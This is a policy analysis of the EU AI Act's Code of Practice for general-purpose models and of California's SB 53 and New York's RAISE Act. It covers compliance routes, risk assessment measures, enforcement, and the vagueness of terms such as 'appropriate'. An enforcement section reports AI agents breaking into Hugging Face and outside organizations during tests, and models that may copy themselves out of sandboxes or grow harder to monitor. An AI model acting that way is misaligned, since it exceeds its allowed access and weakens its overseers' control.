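Article 55 of the Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The article also says how a provider can show that it has done these things:

- **By meeting a harmonized standard.** This is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Meeting it does create a presumption of conformity, for whichever duties the standard covers.
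- **By relying on a code of practice.** Article 56 provides for such codes, and a provider may use one to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard is published. The Act attaches no presumption to this route.
- **By alternative adequate means.** A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that its own approach meets the duties.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes itself as a guide to demonstrating compliance and says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of it. The belief that adherence is proof probably comes partly from how officials promote the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* tells providers that they can show compliance by adhering to the Code, with less administrative work and more legal certainty than by other methods. All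 of this can be true even if adherence creates no presumption of compliance.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer's tests for weapons risks were too weak. If the tests had met a harmonized standard, the Office would presume they were good enough unless it had evidence otherwise. If the developer had instead followed the Code, the Office would count that in the developer's favor but could still conclude that the tests fell short of the Act.

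A developer that carried out the Code's measures only as a formality might not have followed the Code. Under one of its recitals (introductory statements that guide how people read the rest), every commitment should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A signatory that reran a useless test would have trouble reconciling that with the recital, though a recital is a weaker basis for a penalty than a specific duty.

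Providers may have to rely on the Code for a long time. High-risk AI systems, such as recruitment and credit-scoring tools, are a separate category under the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028 because the European standards for them were late.

To sign the Code, a provider only has to fill in a form and email it to the AI Office. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

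Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have signed no part of the Code. The Act still binds Meta exactly as it binds signatories, and the same applies to Alibaba and DeepSeek if they offer covered models in the EU. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that providers outside the Code compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how these providers work. For signatories, the Commission says that enforcement will concentrate on whether they adhere to the Code. So even without a presumption of compliance, much depends on how closely officials examine what signatories did to adhere.

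### One model's path through the Code

Suppose a signatory is training what will be its most capable model. It notifies the Commission and then has four weeks to confirm its safety framework. The framework must in any case be final two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

A framework is a document, so a competent writer can satisfy much of this step. But its capability tiers must be measurable, and the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. This estimate is useful because officials can later compare it with what happened. If a company forecast 2029 but exceeded the tier in 2027, they could ask it to explain the difference.

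Next the signatory identifies the systemic risks. It must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Making these four compulsory closes one gap that Collman and colleagues found in company frameworks, because a signatory can't leave out persuasion on the grounds that nobody understands it well enough. The signatory must also consider a broader list that runs from critical infrastructure to democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm might come about. A team could easily complete this step without analysing the new model, by copying last year's scenarios and changing the model's name.

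The analysis is harder to fake because somebody has to test the model, including open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. The testers must work at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the relevant attackers would. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations and normally requires outside evaluators.

After this work, a signatory may still express its risk estimate as a single word. The Code gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples, alongside numerical ranges. A developer could run excellent tests and then write "moderate," and it would be hard to say which test result would have shown that estimate to be wrong. The Code allows but does not require the probabilities that Collman and colleagues wanted.

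The signatory then compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's capabilities, the model later improves, or users get around the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a developer considers the weapons risk acceptable without extra safeguards if novices using the model complete no more than 20 percent of a set of laboratory tasks. The developer's earlier trials understated what novices could do by up to 5 percentage points, so it lowers the limit to 15 percent. Novices complete 17 percent of the tasks, so the model does not meet the criterion.

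Measure 4.2, which applies at this point, is the part of the Code that most clearly binds a decision. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model, and then repeat the assessment. In the example, the developer might add a filter for weapons questions and test again with the filter on. If the developer released the model after finding the risk unacceptable, it could not satisfy Measure 4.2 with any document.

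The measure also makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic, which signed the Code, cited its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause, but a signatory that had found its own model's risks unacceptable couldn't use that reasoning as an excuse.

The signatory writes the criteria under Measure 4.1 and applies them itself, so Measure 4.2 is only as strict as those criteria. It has to justify how they ensure that the risk is acceptable, and officials can reject a bad justification, but a company under pressure could still loosen its criteria before they required it to stop a release.

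The developer now writes its Model Report. Besides the justification discussed earlier, the report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, how the testers elicited the model, and the limitations of each safeguard. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. These samples are fairly raw product evidence. An official who reads them may notice, for example, that the model failed a task because a tool crashed, which a table of scores would not show.

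The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory that the AI Office thinks is acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to explain why the risks are acceptable but doesn't have to include the test results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials can compare the company's conclusion with its evidence.

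After release, the signatory must still monitor how people use the model. If the model is among its most capable, it must also update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. At least once a year, the signatory must review whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, and record each lapse and the reason for it. A company that records no lapses for years may be very well run, or it may not be checking for them.

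### Assigned roles and "similarly safe" models

Two provisions look especially open to box-ticking. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, and the Code presumes that a signatory has fulfilled it if the signatory assigns four roles as appropriate for the risks:

- A board committee or independent body oversees risk management.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
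- Another executive, who doesn't run research or products, supports and monitors the process.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the process is adequate.

This presumption is real, but it applies to only one measure of the Code and does not affect the Act's own duties. A company could largely qualify for it with an organization chart. The most valuable part is the separation between the executive who monitors risk and the executives who want to ship the model, but its value depends on what happens when they disagree. The chart would not show whether the risk officer had objected to four releases and been overruled each time.

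The rest of Commitment 8 is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, and must promote a healthy risk culture. The presumption covers neither duty. The Code suggests signs of a healthy culture, such as anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. To check whether the roles are more than nominal, an official could ask for the survey results and the risk officer's computing budget.

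The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is more worrying because it removes outside scrutiny. Its purpose is sensible, since a second round of outside testing would probably reveal little when a company has fully assessed a large model and then releases a smaller, weaker version. The company may treat the new model as similarly safe for a given risk if it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and nothing else known about the model suggests a material increase in risk.

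The new model then needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, and the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. It may not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. The company must still write the report, justify the comparison and follow Measure 4.2.

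The comparison is only as reliable as the earlier model's assessment. A model put on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the safe reference without having gone through the Code's process, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, would meet the date condition even though OpenAI did not explain its verdict on the model's biology risk.

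Saturated benchmarks can also miss differences in capability. An old model and a new one might both score 98 percent on a biology test, yet the new one might be far better at coaching a novice through a laboratory procedure. The Code does require state-of-the-art benchmarks, and a test that can't distinguish between two such models arguably isn't one. It also calls for signatories to allow for measurement error.

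The exemption could also let standards drift. Companies may disregard small capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, and a model that has completed the Code's full process can serve as a reference for the next. If each of five successive models scored 2 points higher than the one before, the last would score 10 points above the original, although each comparison would show a gain of only 2 points. An official could prevent this by asking for a comparison with the original model each time.

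The exemption should rarely apply to a new flagship model, since companies build flagships to outperform their predecessors. A company that claimed the exemption for its best new model would deserve close scrutiny.

### How much the draft Code matched existing practice

If the Code only described what companies already did, signing it would change little. Stelling, Yang and colleagues tested part of this idea in an Oxford study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice…* (2025). They searched the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies, including safety frameworks and system cards, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

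This supports the critics who say that rules tend to follow the leading developers. A company with a detailed framework could probably have reused much of its text. But if only five of more than a dozen companies have a relevant passage, most have none, and a relevant passage may promise much less than the measure requires. The study examined what companies had written and explicitly did not assess whether any of them would comply with the law. It also used a draft of the Code with sixteen safety and security commitments, which the final version reorganized into ten.

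The final Code goes beyond some companies' frameworks. It requires serious elicitation from every signatory with a covered model, and Measure 4.2 applies to development as well as release. Several of the frameworks METR compared lacked one or the other, and any signatory with such a framework had to add what was missing, at least on paper.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

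A fine of that size might not be enough by itself. In the earlier example of a $200 million delay, the fine had to exceed $2 billion, and 3 percent of turnover reaches that level only for a company with annual revenue above about $67 billion. Losing access to the European market could cost much more. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

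The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a "first tool of choice" for the AI Office. In these discussions, officials assess a provider's practices and help it improve them. The dialogues began before August 2026, and the Commission said that they would continue and perhaps intensify, and that it would use its formal powers where dialogue wasn't enough.

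Dialogue can be a good defense against checkbox compliance, because an official can keep asking why a low score implies that the model is safe until the company gives a real answer. It can also become the friendly kind of inspection that Coglianese and Lazer feared, in which officials who talk to the same company every month gradually adopt its point of view. The dialogues are private, so outsiders can't tell which is happening.

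The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal dialogues. Each request must include a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

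The security questions soon became urgent because that summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into three outside organizations during tests. On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel, the independent experts who advise it on such models, to discuss losses of control. Five days later Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which describes the Euronews report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent its requests.

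If that account is right, the Office read what it received and wasn't satisfied, which is encouraging. But these incidents had been in the news for months, and it is much harder to know whether the Office reads an uneventful Model Report as critically.

The companies may also have a legal defense. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts models still in testing and reaches only those on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Office won't apply the rules to testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Code covers development before release and calls for sandboxes (isolated environments meant to contain a model) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. A signatory might therefore break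 the Code during testing without breaking the Act. Since the fines are for breaches of the Act, the Code's broader wording might have little legal force.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology policy, told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the August requests and that officials were analyzing the replies (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). In the new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

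Virkkunen said that companies had filed incident reports, but that the reports were incomplete and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and must eventually provide an analysis of the root cause. Companies had apparently filed the required reports, yet the Commission still couldn't say how many incidents there were. Part of the reason may be that, as Virkkunen said, companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which would be a worse problem than poor reporting.

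According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. This suggests that the October "investigation" was still at the information-gathering stage a month later.

In an open letter to EU leaders in November, The Future Society and two other civil society groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to be ready to go beyond requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect. Forty people can read the reports of a handful of companies carefully, but repeating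 the companies' tests on every major model would take far more work.

### What outsiders cannot see

The AI Office receives the full framework and Model Report, except what national security law requires a signatory to remove. For the public, a signatory must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Some of these omissions are justified, since a list of the jailbreaks that nearly worked would help attackers. But a reader of the summary may be unable to tell whether the signatory's conclusion follows from its tests.

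The Commission hasn't named the companies that received its first safety requests, and it doesn't have to publish their answers. Outsiders also can't routinely see whether a company has treated a model as similarly safe, or whether officials have ever sent a justification back. Most importantly, they can't see how often a signatory has found a risk unacceptable under Measure 4.2 and changed its plans.

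People outside the companies also have few ways to prompt an inquiry. The AI Office opened a public complaints tool in August, but it doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, including the safety duties in Article 55. Businesses that build on a provider's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, and employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. If a biologist with no such connection read a published summary and thought its conclusion about weapons was wrong, they couldn't report that through any of the three.

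The AI Office could reveal more without exposing anything dangerous. Once a year it could publish how many Model Reports it received, how many it questioned, how many models companies claimed the exemption for, and how many releases they delayed or restricted after an unacceptable result.

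## Whether "appropriate" and "state of the art" demand judgment

The Code requires a signatory to write "appropriate" risk scenarios, choose "appropriate" safeguards and use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to test its model and estimate the risks. These terms have no fixed measure that an AI Office official could use to check compliance. They might lead a company to think harder about its model, or let it file whatever it already has.

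### How the definitions fit together

Samwald and colleagues define the terms in the Code's glossary:

- "Best practice" covers the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best for assessing and reducing those risks.
- "State of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice."
- "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer still.

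The state of the art is a higher standard than best practice. "Appropriate" means fit for purpose, and a method that meets either standard can still be unfit. Under one of the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. A model's failure on easy biology questions might be enough to rule it out, but a high score would not.

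The regulated companies jointly determine part of this standard, best practice, but outsiders can raise the state of the art. Suppose five companies build all the most capable models, and all five test for weapons risk with question sets and agree that this is the best method available. Question sets are then best practice, however little they reveal, because best practice is defined by what providers accept. If a university showed that laboratory trials with novices predict the danger much better, the trials could become the state of the art even though none of the five companies used them.

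Outsiders have less influence than this suggests, because only the companies can freely test their newest models with the safeguards off. A company that tries an expensive new test may also prefer not to publish it, since officials could then expect the company to run it on every later model.

If officials read the definitions literally, companies would face a harder target because they had adopted a good method. Once all five companies adopted the novice trials and accepted them as best, the trials would become best practice, and the state of the art would have to be something better. A sensible official would presumably accept the trials until a better method existed.

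### Rules and standards

In legal terms, "appropriate" is a standard rather than a rule. A speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Legislators decide in advance most of what a rule requires. With a standard, the driver has to decide what speed is reasonable on an icy road, and the police and the courts may have to decide it again afterwards.

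The argument for a standard over a fixed list is that a company can complete a list without thinking. If the Code required three scenarios for each risk, a company could write three and stop, even if a fourth was the one that mattered. If the drafters had named specific biology tests in July 2025, they might have included one that OpenAI already considered close to saturation. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert and colleagues gave a similar reason for not prescribing safeguards, warning that a fixed set might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive." Schuett and colleagues proposed a similar approach, starting with principles and adding rules later, and Markus Anderljung worked on both.

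The case against a standard is that a company can call its current practice "appropriate". To disagree, officials have to explain why the method doesn't suit its purpose, which may require knowing what a better method would have found. The company has the model, the data and most of the specialists, while the AI Office's safety staff is small. By contrast, if the Code required three scenarios and a company wrote two, anyone could see the breach.

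Legal standards usually become clearer as courts publish decisions, because others can learn from each case. But the AI Office holds its compliance dialogues in private and supervises only a few frontier developers, so one company may never learn from another's case. Unclear duties can also produce more paperwork, because a legal department worried about what "appropriate" requires may write far more than anyone will read.

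Many of the Code's most specific provisions concern what a company must send and when, such as the test samples and the six-monthly updates. Its wording is less specific about the quality of the analysis. This matters for checkbox compliance because officials can check whether a company has sent the required documents much more easily than whether its analysis is sound.

### Two invented providers

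Larch and Rowan are invented companies, and all their figures are invented. Each is about to release a model that does well on biology tests. Measure 2.2 requires them to write risk scenarios that are appropriate in number and detail, and Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm.

Larch writes one paragraph saying that a malicious user might obtain information that helps with a biological weapon, but that the model's safeguards make this unlikely. Larch rates the risk "moderate."

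Rowan writes several scenarios and breaks each into steps. In one, people with no training try to grow and release a known pathogen:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try each year | 10 | 30 | Crime records and interviews with experts |
| Share who get useful advice past the safeguards | 1% | 3% | Red-team results |
| Share of those who complete the laboratory work because of the advice | 1% | 5% | A trial with novices |
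| Share of those who release the pathogen effectively | 10% | 20% | Interviews with experts |

Multiplying the low estimates gives 0.0001 attacks a year, or about a 0.01 percent annual chance of an attack, and the high estimates give about 0.9 percent. Rowan then gives a separate range for the number of deaths.

The top of Rowan's range is 90 times the bottom, and any of the inputs could be wrong. But an official can see where the uncertainty comes from. The laboratory step has the widest range, so a larger trial would help most. If it showed that at most 2 percent of advised novices complete the work, the top of Rowan's range would fall from 0.9 percent to 0.36 percent.

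The AI Office can't object to Larch's use of "moderate," because the Code lists it as an acceptable way to express an estimate. It also can't cite a minimum length for a scenario. But it can object on other grounds.

It can ask how Larch arrived at the word, since Measure 3.4 requires at least state-of-the-art methods for estimating the risk. If Larch can't name a method, or say what finding would have made the risk "high," better wording won't fix the problem.

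The Office can also point to Measure 3.3, which requires Larch to model the risk by building on its scenarios. The glossary describes this modeling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which harm might occur. Larch's paragraph contains no pathway. This is probably the Office's best objection, because it depends least on opinions about what is appropriate.

Larch's Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which a single rating doesn't do. Larch can't easily argue that a simpler method was enough, either. Under the recital, a company doesn't have to use the state of the art if it has conclusively ruled out the risk, but a company that calls a risk moderate hasn't ruled it out.

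Larch could answer that the Code calls for effort in proportion to the risk, that experts disagree about how to estimate the chance of a weapons attack, and that nobody can check Rowan's figures. The last two points have some force, since there may be no settled state of the art for this kind of estimate. But they would defend a careful analysis in words better than they defend Larch's paragraph. A company could exercise the judgment that Larch avoided, without giving probabilities, if it described each step, explained why novices find it hard and said what evidence would change its mind.

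Officials who had read both reports would know what a similar company could do. Confidentiality would probably keep them from showing Rowan's report to Larch, but they could ask Larch for the same kind of analysis. Rowan's work could be evidence of where the forefront is, but it wouldn't make pathway estimates best practice, because other providers might not accept them.

### Reading for purpose and asking for reasons

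Recital (i) ties every measure to the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. It calls this "purposive interpretation" particularly important because AI is developing so fast.

The recital helps when a measure has two plausible readings. An "appropriate" number of scenarios could mean the number a company finds convenient, or enough to cover the main ways the harm could happen. Only the second reading serves the objective, so Larch can't comply just by putting some text under the heading "scenarios."

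Officials can use the recital to choose between readings of the Code, but not to delete words from it, so they can't use it to ban "moderate." Companies can also cite the recital in their own defense. One company might argue that it dropped a saturated test and spent the money on a trial with novices instead, which would be a good use of the recital. Another might claim that its shortcut served the purpose well enough, and officials would then have to examine the evidence.

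Measure 10.1 makes that easier by requiring a company to keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and its justification for choosing a particular method, and to give both to the AI Office on request. This applies whether the method is best practice, the state of the art or something newer, the same options as in the definition of "appropriate." Larch therefore has to justify its method even if it was normal in the industry.

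This moves some of the work from the regulator to the company. Officials can ask why Larch chose its method without first proving that the method was bad, and an empty answer would be evidence that Larch hadn't followed the Code.

But the company has to explain itself only if someone asks, and it may wait until then to compile the material. An employee could therefore write a persuasive reason long after the decision. Officials can guard against this by asking for dated records, such as emails in which staff compared two methods. If Larch's earliest explanation of "moderate" dates from the week after the request, the rating probably didn't come from an analysis.

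Asking for too many internal records can make it harder for staff to research risks. The first draft of the Code would have required the report for the AI Office to match what the company had used internally to make its decision. According to the second draft, some respondents found this onerous, and the drafters saw that it might lead legal departments to require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. They dropped the requirement and asked for the company's reasoning instead. A company could react to Measure 10.1 in the same way if officials treated every doubt in an old email as an admission.

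### What earlier drafts required

Larch would have had more trouble under *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the drafters published in March 2025, four months before the final version. Several requirements changed between the drafts:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | Rigorous analysis to identify the pathways to harm and their sources | At least one scenario for each risk, including pathways and sources | Scenarios "appropriate" in number and detail |
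| Risk estimates | Numbers or words, as appropriate | Numbers where possible and appropriate | Numbers, words or a mixture |
| Risk tiers | An unacceptable tier for each risk, comparable across companies where possible | An unacceptable tier for each main risk, on the company's own scale | For each main risk, at least one tier the model has not reached, on the company's own scale |
| Who judges whether a test is state of the art | The majority of AI safety researchers | Industry consensus or the AI Office | Nobody named |

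Under the third draft, an official could have rejected Larch's scenario at once for leaving out the pathways, and could have asked why Larch hadn't given a number. Under the final Code, the official has to rely on Measure 3.3 and the glossary to reject the scenario, and Larch can reply that the Code doesn't require a number.

The change the drafters explained best concerns numerical targets. The second draft proposed preliminary "key performance indicators" for many measures. For the highest-risk tests, engineers were to spend at least 75 percent as many hours on elicitation as on the company's largest project outside safety. Companies were also to devote 10 percent of their research staff's hours to exploratory safety research. A third target was an average of two kinds of evidence that don't depend on a specific model, which a web search and a literature review might have supplied.

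The third draft removed these targets, in many cases because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming," meaning that a company could meet a target without achieving its purpose. For example, a manager could reach 10 percent by relabeling ordinary research as exploratory. The drafters added that counting elicitation hours didn't suit the size and structure of many providers and wouldn't have been sufficient anyway. They sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

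They were probably right about the targets, but the same reasoning doesn't justify every later change. Even a bad pathway has to give some account of how harm would happen, so the pathway requirement is much harder to satisfy mechanically than a quota of hours. Unlike the drafts, the final text has no notes beside Measures 2.2 and 3.4 to explain why the wording became more open.

The drafters had other reasons for flexibility. They dropped the common scale for risk tiers because it conflicted with letting each company define its own tiers. To avoid unnecessary work, they also stopped requiring companies to repeat evaluations every six months. Both reasons are understandable, but losing the common scale makes supervision harder, because Larch's "moderate" and Rowan's "moderate" may now describe very different risks.

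The Code leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas a rule about results would set that level. LexisNexis (2025) is therefore only partly right to describe the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to "results-focused expectations." The European Commission (2025) says the final chapter outlines "concrete state-of-the-art practices," which fits some provisions much better than it fits Measure 2.2.

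At least one change made the wording stricter. Under the third draft, an industry consensus could establish that a method was state of the art, but in the final definitions, agreement among providers establishes only best practice, and the state of the art lies beyond it. The drawback is that the glossary no longer specifies who decides what counts as state of the art.

The second draft also explicitly excluded saturated benchmarks from the state of the art. The final definition has no such exclusion, so an official who objects to a saturated biology test has to argue that it isn't state of the art. The exclusion was worth keeping because a company can game a target by producing the required number, but if it can't rely on a saturated test, it has to find other evidence.

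### Who fills in the open terms

The AI Office can restore some of this detail without amending the Code. In the third draft, the drafters recommended a full review every two years but thought this too slow to keep up with current best practice, so they looked to AI Office guidance for that. Recital (i) of the final Code still requires readers to interpret it in accordance with such guidance. The Office could, for instance, publish a list of methods that no longer count as state of the art and update it as models improve. It could also specify that an appropriate scenario must describe a pathway to harm.

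Signatories already discuss some of these terms with officials. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the third meeting of the European Commission's Signatory Taskforce, which dealt with how companies should forecast new capabilities and identify scenarios for harmful manipulation. Such meetings could help companies that don't know what officials expect. They could also lead the companies to agree that their current methods are good enough, and their agreement would itself be evidence of best practice. To find out what the state of the art is, officials would have to consult researchers who don't work for the companies.

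## What happens when law binds developers to their own frameworks

Under the EU Code, an official can dispute a company's claim that its method is "appropriate." California's SB 53 gives officials less basis for such a challenge, because it requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework but lets the company choose most of the wording that binds it. The state can fine a company for breaking a commitment in its framework, but not for never making that commitment.

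### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, implement and conspicuously publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, secures its model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

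The law concerns "catastrophic risk," which an analysis by the California State Assembly defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

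Suppose a developer's framework promises a laboratory trial with novices before every release. If the developer skips the trial, it has failed to follow its framework. If it then claims to have run the trial, it has also broken California's ban on materially false or misleading statements, which covers claims about following one's own framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). But if the developer decides that trials are too slow, it can delete the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

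Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, as PolicyRisk notes. A California Legislature bill analysis shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and excused misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

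Gallagher doubts that such fines deter anyone. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then reportedly approaching $20 billion, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. The state might count several violations in one release, but the fines alone would rarely decide whether a company went ahead with it.

### Adequacy and adherence in California and New York

SB 53 is fairly strict about whether a developer follows its framework, but much less strict about whether following it would control the risk. A framework has to address the subjects the law lists, but a developer could address capability thresholds by setting them so high that no model would reach them for years.

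The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain why legislators passed a law but don't impose a duty. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball considers the law's lack of prescription arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

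That leaves public criticism as the main check on whether a framework is adequate, but the public can't read everything. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers may redact trade secrets and security details, though they must explain what they removed and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

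Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York has largely followed it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company with a weak framework could have broken that rule even while fully complying with its framework. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties closer to California's, so neither state treats a weak framework as a violation in itself.

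### Why a developer might promise less

A lawyer who reviews a framework under such a law will worry most about its specific sentences, because it is much easier for a company to break a promise to run a trial with 100 novices before release than a promise to "conduct appropriate testing."

A small fine gives a company little reason either to leave a promise out of its framework or to keep it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that running a promised trial would delay a release, at a cost of $200 million, and that the state would catch a skipped trial half the time. If the fine is $1 million, the company will skip the trial if it would delay the release, and making the promise costs it only 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $50,000 on average.

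If the fine is $500 million, the company will keep the promise, because the expected fine of $250 million is more than the $200 million the delay would cost. But the promise now costs the company $20 million on average (0.1 × $200 million), so the company will leave it out unless it is worth more than that to them. Higher fines therefore make written promises more reliable but also give companies a reason to write fewer of them, unless the law specifies which promises a framework must include.

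On these numbers, SB 53's fine is too small to give developers much reason to write vague frameworks. An investigation could cost them far more, since it can expose internal emails and frighten investors, and precise promises make an investigation easier to start.

Companies also have reasons not to write an empty framework. One is that customers could prefer a developer that says exactly what it tests for. This is probably the weakest of them, because customers also care about price and performance, and most of the people a pandemic would harm aren't customers.

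Staff may matter more, because they can report a danger even when they can't easily prove a breach of "appropriate testing." *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law protects covered employees who report either a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for these reports and, according to PolicyRisk, brief their officers and directors every quarter. The amendments removed contractors from these protections, which leaves a gap if a developer hires outsiders for some of its testing.

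Plaintiffs could use rival frameworks in court as evidence that a developer did too little. If four developers promise a trial with novices and a fifth promises only appropriate testing, a victim's lawyer would ask the fifth why it did less. But Gallagher expects frameworks that companies write for themselves to converge on the weakest rules, which would leave plaintiffs with no stronger framework to cite.

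### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wasn't sure that the model could do this, but couldn't rule it out. The model had exceeded the limits on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, and it completed 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for the previous Codex model. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution, including monitoring of conversations and identity checks for some users.

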